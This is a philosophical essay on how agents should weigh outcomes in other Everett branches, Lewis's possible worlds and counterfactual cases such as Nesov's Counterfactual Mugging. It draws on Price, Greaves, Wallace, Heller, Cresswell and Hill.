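Greaves answered in a panel discussion that questions of justice arise between different people, whereas all of Anna's successors are Anna. Price replies that decision theory applies equally to choices made for the sake of others, such as those people make on their deathbeds. If Anna's winnings went to her daughter, there would be a richer daughter in one branch and a poorer one in the other, and Anna would still have to decide how to weigh them.

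These examples rest on a general claim. Price holds that decision theory places no limit on what agents care about "other than that it be real". Everettians believe that the whole collection of branches is real, so an agent may have preferences about the collection itself. The agent might want to maximise the weighted sum of what happens in the branches, or might want the branches to fare equally. Rationality governs only how agents act on their preferences. For Price, then, existence makes a branch eligible for concern but does not determine how much concern it should get.

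A strict rule against harming any successor would be very hard to follow, though. If Anna crosses the road, a car hits her in some branch of tiny weight, and if she stays at home, the house burns down in another. To choose at all, she has to discount or ignore some real people, and weight is the obvious measure to use. This doesn't prove she should discount in exact proportion to weight, but it makes it hard to ignore weight altogether. Price grants that his principles fall well short of a complete policy, and he takes seriously the possibility that no rational policy exists in an Everett world.

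*Has the Born rule been proven?* (Finkelstein 2009) makes the worry about fairness more precise with an "Egalitarian" who values each dollar equally but wants his successors to fare alike. He prefers a game that pays $2 in one branch and $3 in another of equal weight to a game that pays $1 and $4, though both average $2.50. Wallace's 2009 version of the proof excludes him with the axiom of *diachronic consistency*, which roughly forbids an agent to prefer one plan for his successors over another if none of them would prefer it. The Egalitarian can break this rule because he compares his successors with each other, while each successor cares only about what follows in his own branch.

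Wallace defends the axiom by pointing out that people branch trillions of times a second, so nobody could act on a plan if their earlier and later selves generally disagreed. Finkelstein replies that nobody makes decisions that often, so occasional disagreements need not be irrational. He adds that agents who follow the Born rule care about the weights of the coming branches, while a successor neither knows nor cares about the weight of the branch he is in.

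Wallace had raised a similar puzzle in *Three kinds of branching universe*. He imagined a detector that displays the weight of one's own branch and asked why anybody should care about the reading. He answers that quantum mechanics rules out such a detector. A finer description can always divide a branch further, so Anna has no single branch whose weight could be displayed. Only events, such as "Anna sees up", have definite weights. So her successors have no weight of their own to ignore, but a critic like Price can still ask why the weight of an event should matter to her before the measurement.

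### Caring about more than the payoff

In *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2009) objects that the proof treats an action as worth exactly as much as the bet it carries out, so the payoffs have to include everything the agent cares about. But people also care about how things come about. Anna might mind if the machine that paid her $15 produced a lot of carbon dioxide or killed her family. Schwarz considers including everything she cares about in the payoffs, but then each payoff would describe an entire branching universe, two different procedures could never carry out the same bet, and the axioms would no longer make sense.

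In a comment below the post, a reader named Alastair suggests that Wallace can avoid these examples. On his reading, the payoffs cover everything that matters after the game, including carbon dioxide and deaths, and exclude only events that leave no trace. A game in which a machine killed Anna's family, then restored them to perfect health and removed everyone's memories of it, would then be worth the same as a game without the killing. Most people would probably want to avoid that game, so the reply narrows Schwarz's objection but doesn't remove it.

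Schwarz also denies that a bet's value now is an average of what its payoffs will be worth to the people who receive them. Anna chooses by what she values today, which can include things that no successor will enjoy. She might prefer her successors to receive money in low-weight branches, or care about branches where she doesn't exist at all, and Schwarz sees nothing irrational in this. If he is right, the debate over which successor Anna should expect to become has little bearing on how she should bet.

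Alastair reports Adam Elga's example of a desire for variety. Someone might prefer being an astronaut to being a philosopher, but most want to be an astronaut in one branch and a philosopher in another. This conflicts with dominance, which favours making her an astronaut in both branches because that improves one and leaves the other as it was. Wallace, who discusses a version with a physicist and a musician, replies that a person might likewise toss a coin to decide which friend gets the last piece of chocolate, because she values a fair procedure. Dominance survives if the description of each result includes that fairness. Wallace adds that if the person forgets why she became a musician, she will change careers. That would defeat her plan, but it doesn't show that wanting variety was a mistake. Wallace admits that some examples aren't covered by either reply, such as choosing which of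 two civilisations to start on a new planet, but he considers them too contrived to threaten everyday decisions.

### How experiments could support the theory

Physicists believe quantum mechanics because measurement results occur about as often as the Born rule predicts. But if every possible series of results occurs in some branch, it is unclear how observing one series could support the theory. Greaves hopes that caring weights can solve this problem too.

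Suppose Anna has a credence of 1/2 in each of two hypotheses about the atoms in a batch. On the first, the outcome "up" has a weight of 0.9, and on the second it has a weight of 0.5. She measures an atom and sees "up". If she treats the weights as she would treat probabilities, her credence in the first hypothesis rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.25) ≈ 0.64. Ten "up" results in a row would raise it to about 0.997.

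Greaves justifies this by adapting an argument about betting. In the single-world case, a person who sets her betting odds by her degrees of belief, and revises those beliefs by any rule other than the standard one, will accept a series of bets that loses money whatever happens. In the Everettian case, her caring weights set the odds, and the same series of bets loses money in every branch. Greaves acknowledges that the argument has no force against someone who never revises her belief in the theory.

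Price doubts that Anna has learned anything from seeing up. Both hypotheses imply that up will occur in some branch and down in another, so she could have predicted the total outcome with certainty either way. By this reasoning, her credence stays at 1/2 however many atoms she measures.

When the rival theory allows only one outcome, this reasoning favours Everett's theory, which made whatever result the observer sees certain to occur somewhere. Greaves calls the method *Naive Conditionalization* and considers the consequence absurd. Price defends the method with a variant of Sleeping Beauty. If a coin lands heads, researchers wake Beauty on one of five days, chosen at random, and if it lands tails, they wake her on all five. If she wakes and learns that it is Thursday, this seems to favour tails by five to one, since she was certain to be awake on Thursday after tails but had only a one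 in five chance after heads. Price thinks an Everettian should reason the same way. He does not conclude that Everett's theory is well supported, because any theory on which everything happens would be supported just as easily.

*Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) rejects such easy support, arguing that an observation in a low-weight branch is not strong evidence merely because the branch exists. This fits scientific practice, but the role it gives weights in evidence still needs justification. Greaves and Myrvold (2008) address the problem of statistical evidence directly in *Everett and evidence*. Dawid and Thébault (2014), who argue that the Deutsch–Wallace approach fails to make the theory testable, describe Greaves and Myrvold's strategy as using the Born rule to assign basic, non-probabilistic weights to branches.

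*Against Many Worlds* (2026) argues that a principle of rationality can never explain why weights should count as probabilities, and that nobody may dismiss freak branches as improbable before establishing that weights are probabilities. *Does Probability Require a Single History?* (2026) instead adds a law that gives Born probabilities to the records an observer's successors will find, and holds that this law is enough for prediction and evidence without a proof from decision theory. If that is right, experiments can support the theory even if Price is right about caring, since the law by itself doesn't determine how much Anna should care about each successor.

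### Branches that split off earlier

Anna's bet affects her successors. The Everett interpretation also implies that there are a great many branches she can no longer affect, including those where yesterday's measurements came out differently. In a footnote that Price quotes, Wallace sets these aside as "already effectively disconnected from the agent's branch".

If Anna adds up value across branches, the branches from earlier measurements make no difference to her choice. Suppose yesterday's measurement left her with a sibling in another branch, whose life adds s to her total. Taking the bet is worth 3.5 + s and refusing it is worth s. The difference is 3.5 whatever s is, and would be the same if the sibling did not exist. She may be glad or sorry about how the sibling's life is going, but this gives her no reason to act differently.

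The sum changes if Anna counts correlations as well as causes. If the sibling faces the same bet and is sure to choose as she does, Anna can treat her choice as settling both choices, as in a prisoner's dilemma between twin programs.

An earlier branch can also matter to someone whose values compare branches. If Anna wants her lives to be varied and knows that her sibling became a philosopher, she has a reason to become an astronaut. If she wants them to be equal and knows that her sibling lost $10 yesterday, she has a reason to turn down a gift. These reasons depend on whether the sibling exists, and therefore on whether Everett's interpretation is true. If Anna came to reject it, she would lose her reason to turn down the gift, but her bet on the atom would still be worth $3.50.

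## David Lewis's possible worlds and the charge of moral indifference

If Everett was right, Anna has siblings in branches she can no longer reach, but only in branches that quantum mechanics predicts. The philosopher David Lewis believed in far more worlds. His *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986) defends *modal realism*, the view that every possible world exists as concretely as ours does. If he was right, the existence tag is 1 for every possible world.

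In her first case, Anna wondered whether she could have a reason to help a prisoner who might not exist. A modal realist, by contrast, believes that countless prisoners exist, suffering every kind of pain a prisoner could suffer, yet she still cares mainly about the people in her own world. Critics argue that if she took people in other worlds as seriously as her theory requires, she would have no reason to prefer one act to another.

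### A world for every possibility

For Lewis, a world is a whole universe. Everything in it is related in space and time to everything else in it, but not to anything outside it. Some worlds contain talking donkeys and flying pigs. Phillip Bricker explains in *David Lewis* that these animals are as concrete as ours and differ from them only in their relation to us, since nothing in one world can cause anything in another.

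Lewis thought we should believe in these worlds because they are useful. They let us restate puzzling claims about what must or could be true as plain claims about what exists. "Necessarily, all swans are birds" means that in every world all swans are birds, and "there could be blue swans" means that some world contains a blue swan. Rival theories treat possible worlds as abstract objects, such as complete and consistent sets of sentences. Lewis objected that these theories assume consistency, which is itself a kind of possibility. He did not think his case was decisive, and he accepted that his view's sharp conflict with common sense was a serious disadvantage.

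The theory works only if there is a world for every possibility. Lewis relied here on a principle of *recombination*, which holds roughly that anything can exist alongside anything else, or without it. If one world contains a unicorn and another contains a dragon, some world contains duplicates of both. The principle also rules out necessary connections between separate things.

In Lewis's theory, each person lives in only one world. If Anna could have been a plumber, that is because she has a *counterpart* who is one. A counterpart is someone in another world who resembles her closely in important respects, and more closely than anything else there does. If Anna could do something but doesn't, one of her counterparts does it. Some of her counterparts lived just as she did until a moment ago and are now choosing differently.

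We still need to explain what makes our world the actual one. In *Theories of Actuality*, Adams (1974) introduces the problem by imagining Leibniz's God, who knows every possible world in complete detail and makes one of them actual. Adams asks what that world then has that the others lack, or, in the terms used so far, what an existence tag is.

Lewis answers that our world has no special property that makes it actual. He treats "actual" as an *indexical*, a word like "here" or "I" that refers to different things when different people use it. When Anna calls her world actual, she means only that it is the world she lives in. Her counterpart in another world is equally right to call that world actual.

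Lewis argued against treating actuality as a special property that only our world has. If it were, Anna's counterparts would all be wrong to think themselves actual, despite having exactly the same evidence as she has. Anna could then never be sure that she wasn't one of them. Lewis found this doubt absurd. On the indexical account it disappears, because Anna knows that she is actual as trivially as she knows that she is here.

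### Adams's objection and the drowning children

Adams doubted that the indexical account could explain what is wrong with bringing about evils that will occur in some other world anyway. Our disapproval of doing so, he thought, reflects a belief in the "absolutely, and not just relatively, special status of the actual". He gave the point only a paragraph, but it can be set out as an argument against modal realism:

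1. If modal realism is true, every good and evil that could occur does occur in some world.
2. Which goods and evils occur across all the worlds is therefore the same whatever I do.
3. If an act makes no difference to which goods and evils occur, I have no moral reason to choose it over the alternatives.
4. So if modal realism is true, I have no moral reason to prevent an evil.
5. But I do have moral reasons to prevent evils.
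6. So modal realism is false.

In 2003 Mark Heller gave a more vivid version of the argument, which Cresswell (2005) quotes at length in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can*. Righty is drowning, and only Roz can row out and rescue her. Roz could do it easily, so it would obviously be wrong for her to walk by.

Heller then adds a second child, Lefty, who is drowning on a distant planet called Faarov, where only Lisa can save her. Roz and Lisa are in identical mental states. Whether each of them saves the child depends on an electron in her brain, which spins up if she does and down if she doesn't. By the laws of nature, the two electrons always spin in opposite directions. Whatever Roz chooses, one child will live and the other will drown. Heller thinks that Roz may then have no clear obligation to save Righty.

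Heller argues that if modal realism is true, everyone who could save a drowning child is in Roz's second situation, because a counterpart will always do the opposite. But he thinks it is never permissible to let a child drown when one could easily save it, so he concludes that modal realism is false.

Some philosophers distrust any argument that draws a conclusion about what exists from a premise about what we should do. *Deriving an 'is' from an 'ought'*, a 2024 essay on the Vacchablogga blog, uses Heller as an example. Richard Yetter Chappell (2009) offers a parallel in the comments on *The Normative Irrelevance of the Actual*. It would be bad reasoning to argue that John shouldn't have lied to Suzy, and that Suzy therefore wouldn't have used the truth to harm anyone. We should find out the facts about Suzy before judging the lie. Likewise, we should find out whether the other children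 exist before deciding what Roz owes to Righty.

Lewis did not use this defence. He agreed that we would have a strong reason to reject modal realism if it forced us to revise our whole conception of ourselves as moral agents, but he tried to show that it doesn't.

### Caring about one's own world

Lewis's first reply is that the objection is a problem only for a utilitarianism that tells us to maximise the total welfare of everyone in every world. In ordinary morality, we care most about our families and friends, and perhaps then about our compatriots or our fellow human beings. Lewis thought that if we may favour them, we may also restrict our concern to our *worldmates*, the inhabitants of our own world. He wrote of the evils in other worlds, "They aren't your evils." He also wrote, "Of course our moral aims are egocentric," in a passage quoted in *What Would Lewis Do?*, which takes him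 to be rejecting consequentialism in favour of something more like virtue ethics.

Lewis gave a similar account of ordinary desires. Someone who buys a lottery ticket knows that somebody will win, but she wants to be the winner herself. Hearing that a counterpart had won instead would not comfort her. Cresswell accepts this for self-interested wants but finds it strange as a claim about morality. When people discuss poverty abroad, someone often says that we are responsible for our own. Cresswell points out that this is a substantive moral view, which many people reject.

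The reply is doubtful even as an account of desire. Nolan (2005), in *Selfless Desires*, argues that many of our desires involve ranking outcomes in which we don't exist. For example, a woman might prefer that a massacre had never happened, even if she would then never have existed. It is hard to see that preference as a wish to be a certain way herself. But she could still want *this* world to have had the better history, so the example leaves Lewis room to favour his own world without being self-centred.

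The boundary Lewis draws is harder to defend. Parents can explain why they favour their children by the life they share, but worldmates need share only a space and a time. Anna's duplicate, on a planet too far away for any signal to reach, is her worldmate, whereas an equally similar woman in another world is not. Anna will never meet or affect either of them. If she cares about the duplicate's pain but not the other woman's, her only ground is that the duplicate is at some distance from her, while the other woman has no spatial relation to her.

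Bricker discusses a possibility that makes this look even more arbitrary. It seems reality might include a second region of space and time with no connection to ours. By Lewis's definition, that region would be another world and its inhabitants would not be actual. But if physicists announced that such a region existed and contained people in pain, few of us would think that whether their pain was bad depended on a spatial connection to us.

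This reply has a further gap. Bricker says that ordinary morality does not *prohibit* us from restricting our concern to worldmates, so Roz may favour Righty. But if she is equally free to care about everyone, she may also count Lefty and let Righty drown, and Heller objected that nobody may do this.

Lewis's second reply is better suited to Heller's complaint. Even if good and evil everywhere count equally, a person who brings about an evil is an evildoer, and Roz ought not to become one. She can't change the total of good and evil, but she can choose which she causes. Walking past still counts as causing harm, because Lewis explained causation in terms of what would have happened otherwise, and Righty would have lived if Roz had rowed out.

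This reply doesn't depend on where one world stops and the next begins, so it also implies that Roz should save Righty in the Faarov case, which is supposed to take place in a single world. Anyone who thinks she should save the child in front of her even in that case doesn't need Heller's conclusion about modal realism. The reply won't convince someone who thinks only the amount of suffering matters, because they don't care who causes it. Lewis conceded that modal realism was a problem for such people, but he thought their theory was implausible anyway.

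### Whether the other child is a rival claimant

Cresswell tries to answer Heller without appealing to partiality. He uses Fred Feldman's account of obligation, on which a person ought to do something if some world open to her in which she does it is better than every world open to her in which she doesn't. A world where Roz saves Righty is better than any where she walks past, so she ought to save Righty. Because the account compares worlds one at a time, without regard to whether the unchosen ones are concrete, it gives the same answer whether or not modal realism is true.

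He also argues that Heller has misunderstood the theory. Lewis meant it as an analysis of possibility, so "my counterpart saves the child" means only "I could have saved the child". If Roz walks past and consoles herself with the thought that her counterpart is rowing out, she is only telling herself that she could have rowed out too, which is why we blame her.

This is a good account of how a modal realist can keep using words like "ought" and "could", but it does less to answer Heller's worry about the other child. If Lewis was right, the statement that Roz could have saved Righty is true because a flesh-and-blood child in another world is being pulled into a boat. Heller can still ask why that child's life should count for nothing when Roz decides, and a method that ranks worlds separately assumes that it should without explaining why.

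Cresswell agrees that if the other worlds were disconnected pieces of the actual world, the moral consequences would be the ones Heller describes. He also admits that Lewis may have trouble explaining why they aren't such pieces. But a modal realist who couldn't explain this would already have failed to give an account of possibility, so the moral objection would be unnecessary.

He adds that philosophers who believe only in abstract possible worlds face a similar argument. Suppose it isn't raining, and someone says that Anna ought to bring in her neighbour's washing if it rains. Whatever a merely possible Anna does in a rainy world, some other abstract world, just as real as hers, contains the opposite choice. By Adams's reasoning she has no obligation either way, so the statement is false, and so is every other claim about what people ought to do in circumstances that don't arise. The natural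 response is that we are asking what Anna would owe her neighbour if the rainy world were the concrete one. Cresswell thinks that anyone who says this is already using "concrete" as an indexical, much as Lewis used "actual".

Bob Fischer (2017, cited in Hill's 2022 *Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem*) also defends Lewis but concedes more, allowing that the lives of both children matter. He suggests that we may usually ignore people who aren't actual, just as we may usually ignore the possibility that a demon is deceiving us when we claim to know that we have hands. Letting the child drown is plainly wrong while we ignore them, but once we take them into account, common sense is mistaken, and it would not even be absurd to regret having saved the child. Fischer thinks this is no worse for Lewis than his commitment to talking donkeys.

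The comparison with the demon is weak at one point. We find it easy to ignore the demon because we don't believe it exists, but a modal realist believes the other child does. She needs some other reason to ignore the child, and Lewis's claim that the child isn't her concern is the claim in dispute.

### A version of Newcomb's problem

Hill rejects the assumption, shared by everyone so far, that Roz's choice makes no difference to the total. He thinks a modal realist who could save a child faces a variant of Newcomb's problem, with her counterpart as the predictor. Anna's act is evidence that her counterpart does the opposite, but doesn't cause it, just as the player's choice of boxes is evidence of the prediction without causing it.

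Hill sets out the possibilities in a table like the one for the two boxes:

| | Counterpart saves a child | Counterpart lets a child drown |
|---|---|---|
| Anna saves a child | Both live | One lives, one drowns |
| Anna lets a child drown | One lives, one drowns | Both drown |

Causal reasoners hold the counterpart's act fixed, since Anna cannot influence it. In each column, one more child lives if Anna saves hers, so she should do so. Evidential reasoners consider only the two cells where the acts differ. In both cells, one child lives and one drowns, so if Anna cares about the children equally, she has no reason to prefer either act.

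We can add partiality to this by counting a rescue in Anna's world as 1 and a rescue in her counterpart's world as k, a caring weight. Suppose the counterpart saves her child with probability a if Anna saves hers and with probability b if Anna doesn't. For an evidential reasoner, saving the child is worth (1 + ka) − kb = 1 + k(a − b) more than letting it drown. If the counterpart always does the opposite, a is 0 and b is 1, so the difference is 1 − k. For a causal reasoner, the difference is 1 whatever k is.

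| How Anna reasons | Cares about both children equally (k = 1) | Cares only about her own world (k = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidentially | 0 | 1 |
| Causally | 1 | 1 |

Anna is indifferent only if she reasons evidentially and is completely impartial between worlds. If k is even slightly below 1, she should save the child. If her counterpart were certain to do the same as Anna, like the twin programs in the prisoner's dilemma, the evidential value would be 1 + k, and caring about the other world would give her another reason to save the child.

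Lewis took both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so he could have given Hill's answer, but he never did. Hill is undecided about the problem and offers the answer only to people who share Lewis's view of it. He thinks that people who take one box should regard the charge of indifference as serious.

Heller had tried to rebut this kind of answer in advance. He argued that it matters only that one child will inevitably drown, not whether the inevitability comes from a cause. Hill notes that this closely resembles an argument for taking one box by the philosopher John Leslie. Leslie imagines a symmetrical universe in which he walks up to what looks like a giant mirror and touches the flesh of a double. If he wants a bird killed on the other side, he need only throw a stone on his own side. A causal decision theorist denies that Leslie controls the second stone, and can likewise deny that Anna controls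 what happens to the second child.

### Whether the link holds

The table includes a cell where both children live and another where both drown. If modal realism is true, neither outcome is possible, because the contents of the whole system of worlds could not have been different. Lewis thought it was futile to want the whole system to be different. It is therefore unclear what it could mean to say that one more child in the system lives if Anna saves hers.

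Lewis explained such conditionals by looking at the most similar world in which the first part is true. But no possible world contains all the others, so his account yields no true claim about what would happen to the whole system. Hill therefore adds *impossible worlds*, built from sets of propositions, to represent ways the system could not be. He ranks them by similarity to reality, with the laws of logic and metaphysics counting for most. In an impossible world where Anna's rescue changes her counterpart's act, something must connect the two. A causal connection would contradict the isolation of worlds, and any other kind of necessary connection would violate the principle of recombination. So in the most similar impossible worlds, the counterpart acts as she would have anyway, and Anna's rescue adds a survivor.

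The repair is ingenious, but it gives up part of the appeal of modal realism, which was that it explained possibility without impossible worlds. Hill's impossible worlds are constructions of a kind that Lewis's concrete worlds were supposed to make unnecessary. A causal decision theorist may prefer to say only that Anna causes one rescue and prevents none, without claiming anything about how the whole system would have differed.

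On the evidential side of the comparison, it also isn't clear why Anna's counterpart should always do the opposite. Hill admits that this arrangement of separate worlds would be mysterious without a necessary connection, but he thinks a necessary connection would be just as mysterious. He also thinks Lewis could accept the arrangement because it saves our moral beliefs.

Much of the mystery comes from imagining only one counterpart. Suppose there are 100 worlds in which Anna or a counterpart stands beside a drowning child, and that the child lives in exactly 60 of them. If Anna saves her child, 59 of the other 99 survive, and if she doesn't, 60 do. No particular counterpart has to do the opposite of what she does. If she saves her child, the chance that any given counterpart saves one is only 1/99 lower, but over 99 counterparts this adds up to one child, which cancels the one she saved.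 Her action doesn't affect the other worlds, and she only learns from it whether her world is one of the 60 in which the child lives.

With infinitely many worlds, even this cancelling fails. Infinitely many children live and infinitely many drown, and taking one away from either group leaves as many as before. Anna therefore can't infer from her choice how many of the others survive. Someone who only adds up lives still gets no guidance, because the totals are infinite whatever Anna does. Adding up welfare in a single infinite universe runs into the same problem, so it can't be peculiar to modal realism. For the same reason, a causal reasoner can't claim that Anna's rescue makes the total larger, and has to rely on its being better for one child and worse for nobody.

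### Whether being actual matters in itself

Adams held that actuality must be more than a matter of location if it is to explain our moral concern. In a post on a related question, Yetter Chappell argues that moral principles don't depend on which world is actual. On his view, a complete moral theory is a long list of conditionals, each specifying what we should do in certain circumstances. For example, if wearing mismatched socks caused a kitten agonising pain, it would be wrong to wear them, and this is true whether or not socks have any such effect.

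One commenter objects that we should give up utilitarianism if an oracle told us that persecuting minorities makes people happier overall in our own world. Yetter Chappell replies that if the theory is wrong about such a world, we should reject it now, whether or not that world is ours. In the terms used here, conditional concern does not depend on existence tags.

Anna still has to know which conditional applies to her, but knowing where she is seems to be enough. "If a child is drowning in front of you and you can easily save it, save it" applies to her because a child is drowning in front of her. It applies to her counterpart for the same reason. Neither has to know that her own world has a special status. But a utilitarian might accept a different conditional, about what to do if people are suffering anywhere at all, so the form of moral principles doesn't settle how far they should reach.

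Another commenter asks what "actual" means in the post. For Lewis, only one concrete world is actual, so learning that only one exists would mean learning that the *non-actual* ones do not exist. Yetter Chappell answers that he is counting everything there is, in the widest sense, and that Lewis allows this. The commenter replies that a follower of Lewis would ask how a concrete but non-actual thing differs from an abstract one, and would doubt that anyone could explain it.

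Bricker (2014) sides with Adams against the indexical account. He finds it evident that actuality is absolute and that anything of the same fundamental kind as an actual thing is also actual. On this view, if Lewis's worlds existed, they would all be actual, and a child drowning in one would be as actual as Lefty on Faarov. This makes it harder to dismiss the child as a mere possibility, but it doesn't affect Lewis's second reply, because Roz would still be the one who let Righty drown.

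Suppose instead that actuality is a further property, that only our world has it, and that only actual suffering matters. The charge of indifference then fails, since children in other worlds don't count. But Lewis's argument about knowledge now applies to morality too. A counterpart of Anna who tries to save a drowning child has all the evidence Anna has, yet the counterpart's rescue would be worth nothing. Anna couldn't rule out that the same was true of her own rescue. If she should save the child without first settling whether her world is actual, then its actuality is not what gives her a reason to do so.

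Believing that a world exists, then, does not by itself give Anna a reason to give it weight in her choices. A modal realist can believe that every possible child exists and give weight only to those she could help, without getting any facts wrong or choosing inconsistently. An impartial critic may still accuse her of favouritism, but has to argue both that the other children deserve her concern, which is a moral claim, and that her choice affects what happens to them.

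## Paying for an outcome that did not happen

A modal realist can believe that people exist and still give them no weight. Updateless agents, by contrast, give weight to outcomes they know did not happen. The player with the transparent boxes did this when he left $1,000 behind, although he still got the million he could see. In a harder case, the agent pays money and gets nothing in return.

### Omega's offer

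Vladimir Nesov posed this case in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega is an imaginary being that predicts people's choices and never lies. It tells Anna that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay the $100 after tails. Anna knew nothing about this before the toss, she will never meet Omega again, and nothing else depends on her answer.

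| Anna's policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A person who pays gains an average of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. If someone had described the game to Anna before the toss, she would have wanted to be a person who pays. But the coin has landed tails, so paying costs her $100 and refusing costs nothing.

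Let c be the weight Anna gives to the lost heads outcome, measured against a weight of 1 for the outcome she is in. In dollars, paying is then better than refusing by

−100 + c × 10,000

and this is above zero when c is greater than 0.01. In the earlier formula with existence tags, p is 1/2 for both outcomes, so c is the tag on heads divided by the tag on tails. An agent who updates has c = 0 and keeps the $100. An updateless agent has c = 1 and pays. Anna would also pay if c were 0.02, which means caring fifty times as much about the real outcome as about the lost one.

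According to the overview on LessWrong, the forum where Nesov posted the problem, causal and evidential decision theorists should both refuse to pay. Anna already knows how the coin landed, so even for an evidential reasoner, paying can't be evidence of anything she would like to be true.

Because the threshold is low, she has reason to pay even if she doubts that lost outcomes matter. If she thinks there is one chance in fifty that they deserve full weight, her expected c is 0.02 and paying comes out $100 ahead. That may be good advice for someone who meets Omega, but it doesn't establish whether lost outcomes deserve any weight.

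### The case for refusing

Anna can agree that a person who refuses would have received nothing if the coin had landed heads, and that this would have been a pity. But she replies that it did not land heads. She cared about that outcome while it might still be real, and stopped when she learned that it wasn't. Her concern is conditional, and she can consistently have only this kind of concern.

People who would pay usually answer that their policy does better on average. This argument assumes what it needs to prove, because the average gives the heads outcome half the weight, and the dispute is about whether that outcome deserves any weight once Anna knows it is not real. The slogan that rational agents should win doesn't help either. LessWrong's overview credits Nesov with observing that the slogan could favour refusing, since the person who refuses has $100 more.

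One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* argues from regret. Suppose the coin had landed heads and Omega had told Anna that it would have given her $10,000 if she were the sort of person who pays. She would wish she were that sort of person. According to the commenter, anyone who wants to be the sort of person who does X in situation Y had better do X when Y happens. Another commenter replies that Anna isn't choosing between two equally likely outcomes. The toss is over, she lost, and paying now can't raise her chance of getting $10,000.

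Repeated meetings with Omega would change this, because a person who paid every time would gain about $495,000 in real money over 100 meetings. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that most people say yes when they imagine the game this way. Nesov made the meeting unique to exclude such gains. Anna could also refuse this time and resolve to pay at any later meeting, although Omega might reasonably doubt her resolution, since she could postpone it again at each request.

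Another commenter offers a more ordinary example. A lottery has two tickets left, one of which wins $10,000. While you are out, your friend Bob spends $100 of his own money on one for you. It loses, and he asks for his money back. Most people would pay Bob, but this gives little support to paying Omega. You want to keep Bob's friendship and have him do you such favours again, and he actually spent $100 on your behalf, whereas Omega has spent nothing.

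In a version with higher stakes, from one comment, Omega would have done something of enormous benefit if the coin had landed heads, and now asks for the murder of 15 people. By the same calculation as before, if c is 1, Anna should go ahead whenever the lost benefit was large enough. Most people would refuse, though perhaps only because they think murder is wrong whatever it achieves. In a fairer test, Omega would ask Anna to let 15 people drown because it would have saved 1,000 after heads. If she finds that unacceptable too, her c is below 0.015 when lives are at stake. It is easier to give weight to an outcome that never happened when only $100 of her own money is at stake.

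Updateless agents must also count outcomes that are missing from the story. A commenter imagines No-mega, which never asks for money and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose that before meeting either one, Anna assigned probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega. Being a payer was then worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and being a refuser $10,000 × p, so she should pay only if p was below about 0.33. If she had thought the two equally likely, she should refuse.

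Defenders of paying answer that Omega is standing in front of Anna and No-mega isn't. A further comment points out that this reply relies on updating. If meeting Omega lets Anna dismiss No-mega, then seeing tails lets her dismiss heads. An updateless agent has to compare Omega and No-mega using the probabilities she started with. Anna may well have thought No-mega very unlikely, but Nesov's story doesn't establish that.

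### A version in which refusers always lose

A symmetric version of the problem avoids the circular appeal to averages. LessWrong calls it the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma and credits it to Chris Leong and a user named cousin_it, who each came up with it independently. Omega asks Anna for $100 however the coin lands. It then gives her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

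| Anna's policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay only after tails | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Whether the coin lands heads or tails, Anna's $100 benefits only the outcome that did not happen, so paying is again worth −100 + c × 10,000 to her. If c is above 0.01, she pays either way and always ends up with $9,900. If c is lower, she never pays and always ends up with nothing. She is therefore richer with c above 0.01 whichever way the coin lands, and this comparison does not require averaging over unreal outcomes.

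This is the best argument for giving weight to the other outcome, but someone who refuses to pay can still answer it. After heads, Anna does best in the row "pay only after tails", which leaves her with $10,000. Whatever she would have done after tails, she is $100 better off if she refuses now. She is in a prisoner's dilemma with the version of herself in the outcome that didn't happen, and a causal reasoner defects in that dilemma just as they would against a twin.

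If Anna reasons evidentially, she might pay without caring about the other outcome. If she thinks she would act the same way after heads and after tails, paying now is evidence that Omega has predicted payment in the other case, and therefore that she will receive $10,000. This link is weaker than the one between identical programs, because Anna sees a different result in each case and might react differently. Where it holds, she can pay with c = 0, purely for money she will actually receive.

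In the original problem, no real person receives anything. The overview on LessWrong makes the same distinction between "all-upside" cases, where an updateless agent does better in her actual situation, and "mixed-upside" cases, where the benefit goes to other possible selves. Someone who counts only money that people really receive has a principled reason to pay in the symmetric game and refuse in the original one.

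A further argument adds a side bet to the original problem so that paying comes out ahead in both outcomes. Suppose a refuser has staked X dollars on heads at even odds, so that she gains X after heads and loses X after tails. A payer could stake X − 5,050 instead. She would then have 10,000 + X − 5,050 = X + 4,950 after heads and 5,050 − X − 100 = 4,950 − X after tails, which is $4,950 more than the refuser either way. But she could choose this stake only if she knew about Omega's game before the toss, and in that case she could simply have signed a contract to pay.

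### What the weight might measure

Anyone who pays in the original game needs to explain what c is. It might reflect that the heads outcome exists somewhere else. If Omega tossed a quantum coin and Everett was right, there is a branch of equal weight in which Anna's sibling receives $10,000 because women like Anna pay. In that case, Anna gives up $100 so that a real person can have a hundred times as much.

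Nesov adds a postscript to block this reading, which assumes that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in the overwhelming majority of quantum branches by weight. If heads has a weight of 0.001, c is about 0.001, and paying is worth −$100 + $10 = −$90. A very large universe might still contain duplicates of Anna whose coins landed heads because they left the hand a little differently. Lewis's possible worlds certainly include such a duplicate, though Lewis would not have said that Anna should care about her.

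On this view, whether Anna should give Omega $100 depends on the physics of the coin and the size of the universe. This follows naturally from the idea that a benefit needs somebody to receive it.

A person who treats c as a caring weight doesn't need to know any of this, because she cares about the heads outcome whether or not it exists and pays however the coin was made. But she has to explain why c should be 1. If she is updateless, heads counts as much as tails only because she had no idea beforehand which would happen. If she had believed that the coin was biased nine to one towards heads, c would be 9. It is hard to see why she should care nine times more about something unreal because of what she used to believe about the coin.

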